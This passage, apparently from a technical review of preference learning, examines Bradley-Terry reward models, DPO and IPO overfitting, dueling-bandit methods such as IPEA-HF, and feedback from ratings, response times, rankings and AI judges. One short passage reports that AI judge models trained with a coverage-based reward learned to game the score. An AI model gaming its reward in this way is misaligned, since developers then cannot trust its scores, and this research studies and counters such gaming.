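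The evidence against a single ordering is stronger than the evidence for the proposed explanation, a mixture of several orderings. Fitting one model's answers about the populations of US cities took 4.9 orderings. That question has a right answer, so the orderings cannot all be different values, and they may instead be different mistakes. Chawla and colleagues name two more possible causes that they did not test, comparison on several dimensions and correlated noise. The mixture can recover separate orderings from pairwise answers only because it assumes that each ordering follows a noisy Bradley-Terry model. This is workable with 50 items because there are 1,225 probabilities to fit and only about 50 scores per ordering, but the number of orderings found depends on the assumption.

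### How far do the predictions miss?

The largest test so far, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), uses 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. It builds on an old idea from choice theory that people compare nearly identical options on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often than the overall scores suggest. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues sorted pairs of models by family relationship before looking at any votes, then estimated how much the score gap had to be stretched to match the results.

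For two versions of the same model, the gap in scores had to be 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry implied, which raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57% and one of 70% to 76%. The factor was 1.12 for other models from the same company and 1.26 for different sizes from one generation. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. A newer set of 136,000 votes showed the same pattern, though less clearly.

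These are errors of the first kind, since a single curve cannot fit comparisons between closely related language models and comparisons between unrelated ones. On held-out votes, the predicted odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. Adding four to six parameters roughly halved the error and barely changed the leaderboard order. Preference models that allow cycles, with many more parameters, brought almost no improvement. Cycles do not seem to be the main problem, at least when whole language models are compared and votes are averaged over many users and prompts.

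The result may not apply to reward models, which score individual responses to a given prompt. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the same distortion could arise in reward models, because the training data mix pairs of responses from the same model with pairs from different models, but they did not test this.

### Overfitting when preferences are nearly certain

Even if the model is otherwise right, an option that always wins causes a separate problem, because its best-fitting score is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work out what this does to a language model. Training maximises the score minus τ times a penalty for drifting from a reference model. At the optimum, the odds of producing response y instead of y′ are

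(reference odds) × exp((r(y) − r(y′)) / τ),

where r is the score. If the gap is infinite, the losing response gets probability zero, no matter how large τ is. The penalty stops working just where the data look most certain.

Comparison data often make preferences look more certain than they are. If people prefer y to y′ with probability 0.8 and three of them compare the two, there is a 51% chance that all three choose y. If only one person compares each pair, as is common with language models, every observed win rate is 0 or 1. DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, can overfit to these extreme rates. Using a separate reward model reduces the problem because, in practice, developers stop its training early or penalise large scores, which keeps the gaps between scores finite.

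Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives training a finite target. For each comparison, it pushes the log-odds of the winner over the loser, measured relative to the reference model, towards 1/(2τ). If the reference model produces two responses equally often and one of them always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% when τ is 1 and 99% when τ is 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% in both cases. In simulations with three options and one comparison per pair, DPO ended up always choosing the top option at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. They ran no tests on language models.

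IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, but its objective is the average probability of beating a response from the data. This average is a Borda score, so IPO also prefers B in the A, B, C example when the comparisons are evenly spread.

In one of the paper's examples, option 4 beats each of three others with probability 0.75, while option 1 beats option 2 with probability 0.99 but usually loses to options 3 and 4. The paper reports that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks option 4 and DPO picks option 1, and attributes the difference to the 0.99. But if all pairs are compared equally often and the reference model treats all options alike, the DPO optimum ranks options by total wins, and option 4 has 2.25 expected wins per round of duels against 1.49 for option 1. The reported result must therefore come from something else, such as uneven samples or incomplete training, so it is poor evidence that the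 Bradley-Terry assumption picks the wrong winner here.

IPO can also favor a response that nobody has judged. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three responses, of which people compare only two. The IPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not constrain the probability of the third, so the trained model can put almost all its weight on the third. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in an appendix.

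### The case for using the model anyway

A reward model that doesn't fit the preferences can still be useful if people need only a ranking. The Arena results are one example. Xu and colleagues found another with an AI judge whose preferences among 20 language models were sometimes intransitive on single instructions but contained no cycles when averaged over all instructions. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results gave a rank correlation with Chatbot Arena of 96.4%, up from 95.0% when each model was compared with only one fixed opponent. This method reduced the effect of the inconsistencies, though the improvement was small.

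Some theory also supports using a reward model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves guarantees for fitting scores that hold even if Bradley-Terry is wrong, with extra terms for how far the best available scores fall short. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fits perfectly when the data are collected by always taking the winning response from one source and the losing response, independently, from another, such as a strong and a weak language model. The scores then describe the difference between the two sources, which is useful only if that difference is what people care about.

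Developers of reward models often clean the data instead of changing the model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation to preferences that are partly intransitive. Its pipeline looks for clusters of contradictory labels, then corrects them or gives them less weight. Its labels agreed with human judgments 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for labels from people alone. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but the pipeline corrects cycles using another reward model, which cannot represent them, so it will also remove cycles that reflect real disagreement.

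The case for keeping a reward model depends on why it does not fit the preferences. If the curve relating scores to choice probabilities has the wrong shape, a few extra parameters can correct it. If features are missing, neural scores can make up for them, as the neural dueling bandits did in simulation, provided the input contains the information. The case is weaker for options without features, because Heckel and colleagues showed that the model saves few comparisons there even when it is right. If preferences among three options form a cycle, no network of any size can give the options scores that reproduce it. Cyclic preferences require a method without scores, such as Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average.

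## How can one answer count for other pairs without a reward model?

A diner who prefers lamb curry to tomato soup will probably also prefer chicken curry to pumpkin soup. A reward model predicts this by scoring all four dishes. A method without scores can instead count the answer about one pair as evidence about another. That answer is then a *related observation* for the second pair, and its *dependency weight*, a number from 0 to 1, determines how strongly it counts. A few answers can therefore cover many pairs, and preferences may still form cycles because each pair can keep its own estimate. It is hard to know which answers to share, and every method of this kind needs an assumption about that.

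### Treating a group of options as one

The simplest approach is to group similar options. *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandits* (Huang, Wang and Li, 2023) deals with design problems that have several goals, such as making a product both light and cheap. A search program produces a hundred or more candidate designs, none of which beats another on every goal, and a person has to find the trade-off they like best. The algorithm groups designs that achieve similar results on the goals and treats each group as a single option. Double Thompson Sampling picks two groups, the person compares a random member of each, and the algorithm records the answer for both groups. Putting 100 designs into ten groups cuts the number of pairs from 4,950 to 45.

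The chance that one group beats another is averaged over all pairs of their members, so the group that contains the best design can lose. For example, if one of a group's two designs beats each member of a rival group 70% of the time and the other does so 20% of the time, the group wins only 45% of its duels against that rival. Huang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming "tight clustering", meaning that every member of the best group beats every design outside it. Under that assumption, regret is at most of order C² log T for C groups, compared with N² log T for N separate designs.

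Regret in this bound measures the quality of the groups, so it doesn't account for finding the best design within the winning group. This omission matters little in this application, because the search program next produces new designs close to the preferred ones, and the next set of questions divides those into finer groups.

The assumption is harder to defend for a fixed list of options. Wang and colleagues found no clear groups among ten kinds of sushi using features such as price and heaviness of taste. Ten cars separated fairly well, into four groups and two cars on their own. Even clear groups don't guarantee that the assumption holds, since buyers can love one car and avoid another that shares nearly all its listed features.

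*MergeDTS* (Li, Markov and colleagues, 2018) also divides up the options, but into batches that aren't based on similarity. Because these batches are arbitrary and each answer counts for only one pair, Wang and colleagues are wrong to list the method among those that assume clearly separated groups. MergeDTS compares options only with others in the same batch, drops any option that has clearly lost to a batch member, and merges batches once half the options are gone. The Condorcet winner survives whichever batch it starts in because it beats every other option there.

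MergeDTS needs fewer comparisons because it considers fewer pairs, not because it learns more from each answer. With 100 rankers in batches of four, it starts with 150 pairs instead of 4,950. Its regret bound is of order K log T, without RUCB's separate K² term, but it divides by the square of the smallest margin between any two distinguishable rankers, even if both are bad. The proof also assumes that at most a third of the rankers are "uninformative", meaning that they return documents in random order, as 181 of the 700 rankers in a Yahoo dataset did.

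### Assuming that similar options do about equally well

*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) presents KernelSelfSparring, an algorithm that estimates each option's chance of beating the best option. It assumes that this chance changes smoothly with the option's features, so it doesn't need groups. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve to scattered, noisy observations and gives the uncertainty at every point. The user chooses a formula, called the kernel, that sets how closely two options' chances should agree given the distance between them.

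In each round, the algorithm draws two random curves that are plausible given the answers so far. It compares the options at their peaks, then records 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Each result shifts the estimates for all similar options, so the method can handle infinitely many options.

This removes the logistic curve but still gives each option a single score, and the option with the highest score counts as best. KernelSelfSparring therefore cannot represent a cycle. Sui and colleagues assume a total order and approximate linearity, which means that if option i is better than j, and j is better than k, then i's margin over k must exceed j's margin over k by at least a fixed multiple of i's margin over j. They note that this is stricter than strong stochastic transitivity, which the printed probabilities for the arXiv rankers already violate.

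Their regret bound covers only a version that treats the options as independent. They conjecture a similar result for the version with a kernel. In simulations with 30 options and 100 rounds, KernelSelfSparring had much lower regret than BOPPER, an earlier method that fits a Gaussian process to the entire preference matrix. The simulated answers came from scores passed through a logistic curve, which suited KernelSelfSparring. BOPPER's approach is more natural when preferences may form cycles, but BOPPER was so slow that they tried it on only one problem.

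### How IPEA-HF shares answers

In *Preference is More Than Comparisons*, Wang and colleagues keep a separate estimate for every pair, as RUCB does, but also add answers from other pairs to each estimate. They call their method IPEA-HF, for interactive preference elicitation with augmented human feedback.

1. Build a similarity graph by linking options whose features are similar enough. The experiments required a similarity of at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.
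2. For every pair, compute a win rate and confidence bounds from its own answers and from any related observations.
3. Give those bounds to RUCB or Double Thompson Sampling, which chooses the next pair.
4. Ask the person and record the answer.
5. Use the graph to find related pairs, get a dependency weight for each, and store the weights for later rounds.

In the diner example, the graph might link the two curries to each other and the two soups to each other. A comparison of lamb curry with tomato soup is then related to the three other pairs of a curry and a soup. A comparison of the two curries is not related to any other pair, because the method shares no answers when both options belong to the same group.

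This method is more flexible than treating each group as one option, because an option can belong to several overlapping groups, but it needs many weights. The stored list had 224 entries for the ten kinds of sushi and about 4.3 million for one set of 100 designs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of narrowing the search would considerably reduce the computation needed.

### Asking a language model for the weights

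The weights can come from the person or from a language model. For sushi and cars, they came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023 that is now long outdated. The sushi prompt tells the model that it is helping to find out what a user likes. It describes four items, A to D, by their features and states that the user strongly prefers A to B. The model has to reason briefly about how this affects the likelihood that the user prefers C to D, then give a score from 0 to 1.

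In Wang and colleagues' example, A and C are both shrimp, B is sea eel and D is salmon roe. The model output a score of 0.8, with the explanation that C resembles A and both sell well. The item descriptions wrongly classify shrimp as a blue-skinned fish and salmon roe as squid or octopus. The prompt also describes the preference as strong, although the user may have chosen A only once and by a narrow margin.

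A more serious problem is that the prompt requests the likelihood of a preference, while the algorithm needs a measure of how strongly one answer bears on another. Suppose the choice between A and B reveals nothing about C and D, and people like C and D equally. A sensible estimate of the likelihood of preferring C to D is 0.5, so the algorithm would count an irrelevant answer at half weight. If C is far more popular than D, the score could be 0.9 without any connection between the two pairs. A score of 0.2 could mean that liking A makes a preference for D more likely, but the algorithm would still treat a win for A as weak evidence for C.

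### How much is a related observation worth?

Suppose a pair has d direct answers and r related observations, and the weights of the related observations add up to W. The augmented win rate of option i against option j is

(direct wins + related wins) / (d + W).

Related wins are the times when the option that corresponds to i won its own duel. The confidence bounds lie on either side of this rate, at a distance of

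(1/η) × √(α ln t / (d + r)), with η = (d + W) / (d + r).

Here t is the number of rounds and α sets the width, as in RUCB. The quantity η is the average weight of all the answers, where each direct answer has weight 1. Substituting η into the formula turns the distance into √(α ln t / N), where

N = (d + W)² / (d + r).

N is the effective number of comparisons, meaning that the interval is as wide as RUCB's would be after N direct answers. N equals d when there are no related observations, and d + r when all related observations have weight 1. The table gives N for a pair with ten direct answers.

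| Weight of each related observation | N with 40 related observations | N with 400 related observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 410 |
| 0.8 | 35.3 | 265.6 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 107.6 |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 41.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

Forty related observations with a weight of 0.8 are worth about 25 direct answers. With a weight of 0.3, they make the interval slightly wider than it would be if the algorithm ignored them. Even a related observation with a weight of 0 widens the interval, because it increases d + r without increasing W.

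Wang and colleagues derive a threshold for a useful weight. One more related observation narrows the interval if its weight is greater than

(d + W) × (√(1 + 1/(d + r)) − 1).

This is roughly half the average weight so far. For a pair with only direct answers, the threshold is 0.41 after one answer and 0.49 after ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of answers grows.

The threshold applies to one observation at a time, so it can mislead when many arrive. If there are already ten direct answers, each of the first 13 related observations with weight 0.3 widens the interval, and N falls from 10 to 8.4. Each further observation narrows the interval, because the average weight is then low enough. N passes 10 again at the 45th related observation and is above 41 with 400. An algorithm that applied the threshold strictly would reject all of these observations, although 45 or more together would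 have narrowed the interval.

### The three theorems

The first theorem extends RUCB's guarantee to the augmented bounds. It assumes that each related observation is a win with probability w × p(i,j), where w is the observation's weight and p(i,j) is the win probability of the pair it is used to estimate. If α is above 1/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals for all pairs contain the true probabilities in every round after round C(δ).

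A direct answer is a win with probability p(i,j), and a related one with probability w × p(i,j), so the expected share of wins among all the answers is η × p(i,j). The formulas divide by η to recover p(i,j), but this also multiplies the random error by 1/η. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to differ from its expected value, even when the results have different probabilities.

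The starting round is

C(δ) = [ (4α − 1)K² / ((2α − 1)δ) ]^(1/(2α − 1)).

Zoghi and colleagues had already used this formula for RUCB. With α = 1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee starts after 6,000 rounds for ten options and after 600,000 for 100 options. With α = 0.51, as in the RUCB experiments, it starts after more than 10²⁵⁰ rounds even for ten options. The main experiments with IPEA-HF used α = 0.1, to which the theorem does not apply, so good results there do not test it.

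The second theorem limits how many observations, direct and related, a pair collects when RUCB chooses the pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total never exceeds the larger of C(δ) and

4α ln t / (w² × Δ²),

where w is the smallest weight among the pair's related observations and Δ is the smaller of the two margins by which the Condorcet winner beats the pair's options. With α = 0.51, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the second quantity is about 1,900 if all the weights are 1. It is 2,900 if the smallest is 0.8 and about 21,000 if the smallest is 0.3.

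Wang and colleagues emphasise a trade-off in using related observations. These count towards the total required, so the person may have to answer fewer questions about the pair itself, but a low weight raises that total. They conclude that an algorithm should borrow only from strongly dependent pairs. The bound exaggerates the effect of a low weight because it uses the smallest weight, while the width of the interval depends on the average weight.

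The third theorem is about regret. It assumes that dependencies run both ways, so that if one pair borrows from another, the other borrows from it too. Wang and colleagues argue that the options then form C groups, which may overlap. If K̂ is either C or the size of the largest group, whichever is greater, regret is at most of order

K̂² log T / w,

where w is now the smallest weight anywhere. The C² part comes from comparisons between groups, which share their answers, and the rest comes from comparisons inside a group, which do not. The proof takes the number of observations per pair from the second theorem, which divides by w², so the regret bound should probably do the same. For w = 0.3, that changes the factor from 3.3 to 11.

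### Checking the theory

The calculations below are not in the paper. They apply its formulas to simple cases, using the pseudocode and proofs in its appendices.

The first theorem makes an odd assumption about weights. Suppose option i beats option j with probability 0.6, and this pair borrows answers from a comparison of m with n at a weight of 0.8. The theorem requires m to beat n with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. So m must lose to n slightly more often than it wins, even though this comparison is supposed to provide evidence that i beats j.

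The same condition has to hold when both pairs are reversed. Option j beats i with probability 0.4, so n should beat m with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. But if m wins 48% of the time, n wins 52%. A different weight for the reverse direction would not help, because it would have to be 0.52/0.4 = 1.3, and weights cannot exceed 1. In general, if neither i nor j is certain to win, both conditions can hold only if both weights are 1.

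The proof nevertheless relies on symmetry between the two directions. It checks each pair's interval in one direction only and assumes, as Zoghi and colleagues do, that i's lower bound against j equals one minus j's upper bound against i. This holds for RUCB because its estimated win rates for i and j add up to 1. In IPEA-HF, the two estimates add up to 1.19 when there are ten direct answers and 40 related observations at weight 0.8 in both directions.

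**An interval that excludes the truth.** Now suppose the two pairs really are alike, with i beating j and m beating n 60% of the time each. The algorithm has ten direct answers and 400 related observations with a weight of 0.8. Such a ratio is realistic, since in the set of 100 designs with 4.3 million stored weights, a typical pair had hundreds of related pairs. If the results match the true rates, there are 6 direct wins and 240 related wins, so the estimate is

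246 / (10 + 320) = 0.75.

After 410 rounds with α = 0.51, the interval runs from 0.64 to 0.85, which excludes the true value of 0.6. With α = 0.1, it runs from 0.70 to 0.79. The estimate is too high because the pseudocode counts each related win as a full win but each related answer as only 0.8 of an answer. As related observations accumulate, the estimate approaches 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, instead of 0.6.

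This bias can make a losing option appear to win. If i and m each win 45% of the time, the estimate for i approaches 0.56 and the estimate for j approaches 0.69, so i and j each appear to beat the other. Inflated estimates also keep weak options in RUCB's pool for longer.

Wang and colleagues argue that the method can recover from mistaken weights because a related observation always has less influence than a direct answer, and its influence fades as direct answers accumulate. This is true of the width of the interval, but a related win with a weight of 0.8 raises the estimate more than a direct win does. In the example, the pair would need 640 direct answers before the estimate fell from 0.75 to 0.65. They also write that the algorithm refines or discards wrong dependencies over time, but the pseudocode has only an optional step that updates the similarity graph, and no step that compares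 a weight with the direct answers.

A simple repair is to count each related win as 0.8, matching its weight, instead of 1. The paper's main text leaves room for this because it doesn't specify how a related observation enters the estimate; only the pseudocode counts every related win as 1. With this change, the estimate would be (6 + 192)/330, which is exactly 0.6, and it would be correct in both directions. The first theorem's argument would then need only that the two pairs have the same win probability.

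The repaired version would still be biased if the probabilities differed, but the bias would have a clear limit. For ordinary bandits, *Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms* (2025) links two options only if their average rewards differ by less than a set amount. Suppose a dueling bandit borrowed only from pairs whose win probabilities differed by at most 0.05. With ten direct answers and 40 related observations at weight 0.8, the related observations would make up 76% of the total weight, so the bias would be at most 0.038. At weight 0.3, it would be at most 0.027. Low weights would then limit the damage from a poor match. IPEA-HF's weights imply no such limit, because a score of 0.8 from a language model does not determine how far apart the two probabilities can be.

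**The regret bound**

The groups in the third theorem must cover all K options, so the number of groups times the size of the largest group is at least K. K̂ is at least as large as each of these two numbers, so K̂² is at least K. For 100 options, the best case is ten separate groups of ten, which gives K̂² = 100. Five groups of 20 or 20 groups of five would give 400.

Zoghi and colleagues had already proved a bound of order K log T for plain RUCB, without any shared answers. So even with perfect weights, the new bound scales no better with the number of options, and dividing by the smallest weight makes it worse. Wang and colleagues compare the new bound with Huang and colleagues' bound of C² log T, which can be much smaller than K log T but applies only to finding the best group.

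Sharing answers can still help. If 100 options consisted of ten groups of ten near-identical items, 200 questions would provide an average of about four answers for each pair of groups, and each answer would count for every pair of options across those two groups. Without sharing, the same questions would provide one answer for every 25 pairs of options. The benefit comes early, when most pairs have no answers of their own, while the theorem describes how regret grows in a long run. IPEA-HF had lower regret than plain RUCB in the paper's simulations, but the third theorem does not explain why.

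### The assumption that replaces the reward model

IPEA-HF assumes that an annotator can look at two pairs of options and tell how the result of one bears on the result of the other, rather than assuming a single set of scores. The theorem as written requires the annotator to know the ratio between two unknown win probabilities. The repaired version requires it to recognise pairs whose probabilities are nearly the same. Both versions are model-free, but their assumptions about the annotator can still be wrong.

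Wang and colleagues criticise reward-model methods because their intervals may not contain the true probability when the model is wrong. The criticism is fair, but IPEA-HF's intervals can also miss the true probability when the weights are wrong. Linear methods such as Saha and Gopalan's have a guarantee when the model is right, and IPEA-HF has one when its own assumption holds.

In IPEA-HF, a wrong weight distorts only the pairs that borrow answers through it, and enough direct answers can outweigh it. A cycle among options that borrow no answers will show up in the estimates, while a reward model can never represent one. However, a reward model learns its parameters from people's choices, and a researcher can check its predictions against comparisons left out of training. IPEA-HF takes its weights from the annotator and does not fit them to the data. A user could check these weights by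 comparing the win rates of pairs that the annotator considers closely related, but this would take many direct answers about both pairs, which the method is meant to avoid.

The annotator's reasoning may also assume a reward model. In Wang and colleagues' car example, the user prefers a manual SUV to an automatic sedan. GPT-3.5-Turbo inferred that this user probably cares more about body type and transmission than about engine size and fuel consumption, and gave a score of 0.75 because item C shares those two features with item A. A linear reward model scores items in the same way. If a user's taste doesn't work that way, for example if they like manual transmission only in small cars, the annotator can make the same mistake as the reward model it replaces.

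Wang and colleagues name several limitations. The regret bound requires dependencies to run both ways, which they may not, and the analysis does not cover the version that uses Double Thompson Sampling. The method has no clear rule for how much evidence to borrow, does not adapt when preferences change, and has no explicit protection against biased annotations. They warn that weights from a language model could reflect unfair or offensive assumptions about people, which matters more in areas such as healthcare than in choosing sushi.

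## What can other kinds of feedback and AI-generated answers add?

A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers, but not how strongly or why. Ratings and response times can show how strong a preference is, written comments can explain it, and a language model can supply extra answers cheaply. All of these can reduce the number of comparisons a person has to make. But response times hardly help with near-ties, which account for most of the comparisons, and a language model may make the same mistake every time.

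### Ratings combined with duels

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, study an algorithm that gets both a yes-or-no rating of one option, such as a thumbs-up, and the result of a duel in each round. Total regret is α times the regret from ratings plus 1 − α times the regret from duels, where α is between 0 and 1. Ratings and duels must rank the options in the same order, but the sizes of the gaps between options can be unrelated across the two.

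In Komiyama and colleagues' bound for duels alone, ruling out an option takes total evidence of about ln T. Wang and colleagues prove that evidence from ratings and duels counts towards the same total. Regret is therefore lowest when all the evidence about an option comes from whichever kind of feedback adds less regret per unit of evidence. Mixing the two leads to more regret unless they are tied on that measure.

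Suppose T = 10,000 and α = 1/2. The best option gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time, option B 60%, and option C 40%. B and C each win 40% of their duels against the best option.

| | Ratings needed | Weighted regret from ratings | Duels needed | Weighted regret from duels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 408 | 20.4 | 457 | 11.4 |
| **C** | 48 | 7.2 | 457 | 11.4 |

Duels with the best option are the cheaper way to rule out B, and ratings are the cheaper way to rule out C. Getting half the evidence about B from each would add 15.9. (These figures use the average regret of the two options in a duel. The paper defines regret the same way, but its printed bound omits the resulting factor of 1/2.)

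The simpler of the paper's two algorithms, ElimFusion, drops an option as soon as either the ratings or the duels show it is worse than another. In simulations, this reduced regret by 81% compared with keeping separate lists of candidates for ratings and duels. The other algorithm, DecoFusion, explores with one kind of feedback in each round and uses the other for the option that looks best. ElimFusion's regret was about 41 times as high as DecoFusion's in one setting, partly because ElimFusion explores pairs inefficiently.

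Whether ratings or duels are more informative depends on the options. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which both kinds of feedback follow the logistic curve and every option is good. If the best option has a score of 5 and its rivals have 4, people approve of them 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, so ratings barely separate them, but the best option wins 73% of its duels. In the paper's other example, ratings are more informative because the gaps between scores are so wide that the better option wins almost every duel.

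Combining ratings with duels can mislead an algorithm if the two produce different rankings. If diners rate a familiar dish highly but choose a more unusual one when they see both, the algorithm could eliminate the dish that wins every duel because its ratings are lower.

### Why a quick answer suggests a strong preference

People tend to decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) describes this with a drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. While a person is deciding, the evidence moves up and down at random but drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the score gap, u. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a barrier at a or −a, so a cautious person has a higher a. This gives

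chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au)),

mean decision time = (a/u) × tanh(au).

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the scores multiplied by 2a. If a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, the mean choice divided by the mean time is u/a. An algorithm can therefore compute this ratio for each pair and find the feature weights by ordinary linear regression.

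The table shows what the model predicts for a = 1. The last column gives the number of untimed answers needed to estimate the size of the gap as precisely as one timed answer does.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time | Untimed answers equal to one timed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

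Response times reduce the problem of saturation. Gaps of 2 and 3 lead to nearly the same choices, but the mean decision time is about a third shorter for the larger gap.

Timing the answer adds almost nothing when two options are nearly tied. If choices between arXiv rankers 1 and 2 followed this model, a timed answer would be worth 1.007 untimed ones, and finding the better ranker would still take about 270 comparisons. So response times help mainly when options have features, because the size of the gap between one pair of options then helps to predict the gaps between others.

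### Do response times help in practice?

To test the method, the 2024 paper fitted the model to real choices and response times from 112 people in three experiments with snacks and food gambles. It then simulated new answers from each person's fitted model. The algorithm had limited time to find the best option, for example 50 to 300 seconds for 17 snacks. Using response times reduced the error rate in all three experiments. However, the simulated people followed exactly the model that the method assumes, so the tests don't show how well it works when people are distracted or tired.

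Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the idea to previously collected data and to neural reward models. They prove that, for linear scores, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the scores when learning from choices alone, but polynomially when response times are included. Their tests also used simulated response times.

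*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes less about response times. It uses only their order, and compares them only within a group of similar answers, such as those from one person. Within each group, it treats a quicker answer as a sign of a larger score gap. With simulated times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to perform equally well.

Using real response times did not help. The data came from 227 crowd workers who compared AI responses. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were uninformative because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. Differences in length between the AI responses probably obscured the signal further. Asking workers whether a preference was slight or clear gave no significant gain either.

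Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better signal. With it, the reward model needed about 30% fewer pairs to reach the same score on an outside benchmark. This is useful for a project that already collects four judgments per pair, but collecting them just for this purpose would cost far more than it saves.

Response times can also help when people disagree. In the earlier example, no number of choices could show whether option A was worth 8 or 10 to its supporters, but in a drift-diffusion model, supporters would answer faster if it were worth 10. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give each choice a weight that depends on its response time. They prove that the weighted average approaches the population's average score gap, even if every answer comes from a different anonymous person.

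They tested this on 98 people who chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The method estimated the relative importance of money and delay from anonymous answers, and they compared the result with the average of estimates made separately for each person. The angle between the two was about 4 degrees, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for a Bradley-Terry fit, so the ordinary fit was already close. The method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious, so someone who habitually clicks fast would count as having strong preferences.

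*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports a related result for models that infer a new person's preferences from examples in the prompt. Such a model cannot adapt to every possible person from choices alone, but it can if it is also given response times and people's decisions follow the drift-diffusion model.

### How many pairs is a ranking worth?

A person who ranks ten dishes gives 45 pairwise comparisons at once, but some of them follow from others. If the curry ranks above the stew and the stew ranks above the soup, the curry must rank above the soup.

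The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, makes it possible to measure the overlap. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each score, then picks a favourite from the rest, and so on. If the scores are nearly equal, a ranking of m options gives as much information about them as

2 × (m − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m))

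separate comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. Naming only the favourite is worth 2(m − 1)/m comparisons.

| Options shown | Pairs settled by a ranking | Worth of the full ranking | Worth of the favourite alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

A reward model that treats the 45 results from the ranking as independent will produce intervals only about 56% as wide as they should be. RUCB can use all 45 as separate answers, because its proof adds up the chances of error pair by pair and doesn't require different pairs to be independent. RMED combines evidence across opponents, so it would overstate the evidence against an option that did badly in one ranking.

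Ranking ten options also takes less reading than making 14 separate comparisons, which involve 28 options. But sorting ten options takes about 22 pairwise comparisons on average even with the best method, so ranking them may be hardly less work than answering 14 separate questions. A ranking also forces one person's preferences into a consistent order, which hides any cycles.

### Written reasons

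A written reason can reveal a feature that is missing from a reward model. The diner who avoids peanuts could say so in one sentence instead of rejecting dish after dish.

Wang and colleagues, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, use such explanations to train AI judges. A judge rewarded only for choosing the right response can do well by guessing, since there are only two options, so it can make a correct choice but give a flawed critique. Their method gives the judge nothing for a wrong choice, one point for a right one, and a bonus if the main points of its critique match those of a human critique.

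A second language model does the matching. On 49 hand-checked critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time without a human critique for comparison and 92% of the time with one. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the human critiques contain information the model would otherwise miss.

Two small judge models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, chose the right response more often when their training included the bonus. The advantage appeared after about 70 training steps and lasted. Because written critiques are expensive, Wang and colleagues also trained a model on a limited set of them to predict the judge's score where no human critique existed. This worked about as well as using human critiques for all the data.

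A judge loses the matching bonus when it gives a sound reason that the human didn't mention. Scoring a critique only by how many of the human's points it covered encouraged judges to game the score, so the final measure also penalises extra points. These experiments trained a judge on many people's comments, so they do not show how many questions a comment would save when learning one person's taste.

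### Answers from a language model

A language model can also answer comparisons in a person's place. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave Gemini 3 a written description of what a stakeholder wants, then asked it to choose between imagined outcomes that differed in at most two features. They fitted feature weights to its choices for three tasks: setting pandemic rules, giving insulin and driving on a highway. The resulting reward functions matched the true objective better than those the model wrote directly from the same description. The person still has to write the description, and the model has to guess about anything the description omits.

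AI-generated answers match people's own better on some questions than on others. The AI-assisted labels in the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, for example, agreed with people less often on subjective questions than on objective ones. People's own inconsistency also limits agreement. Repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that people pick the response they favour only about 80% of the time. If so, even a model that always named their favourite would agree with only about 80% of their answers. The paper therefore tested models only on the "much better" judgments.

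An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the errors cancel out. Suppose a company wants to know how often people prefer chatbot A's response to chatbot B's across many prompts. The true rate is 55%, but an AI judge picks A only 45% of the time, perhaps because B writes longer responses and the judge likes length. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance:

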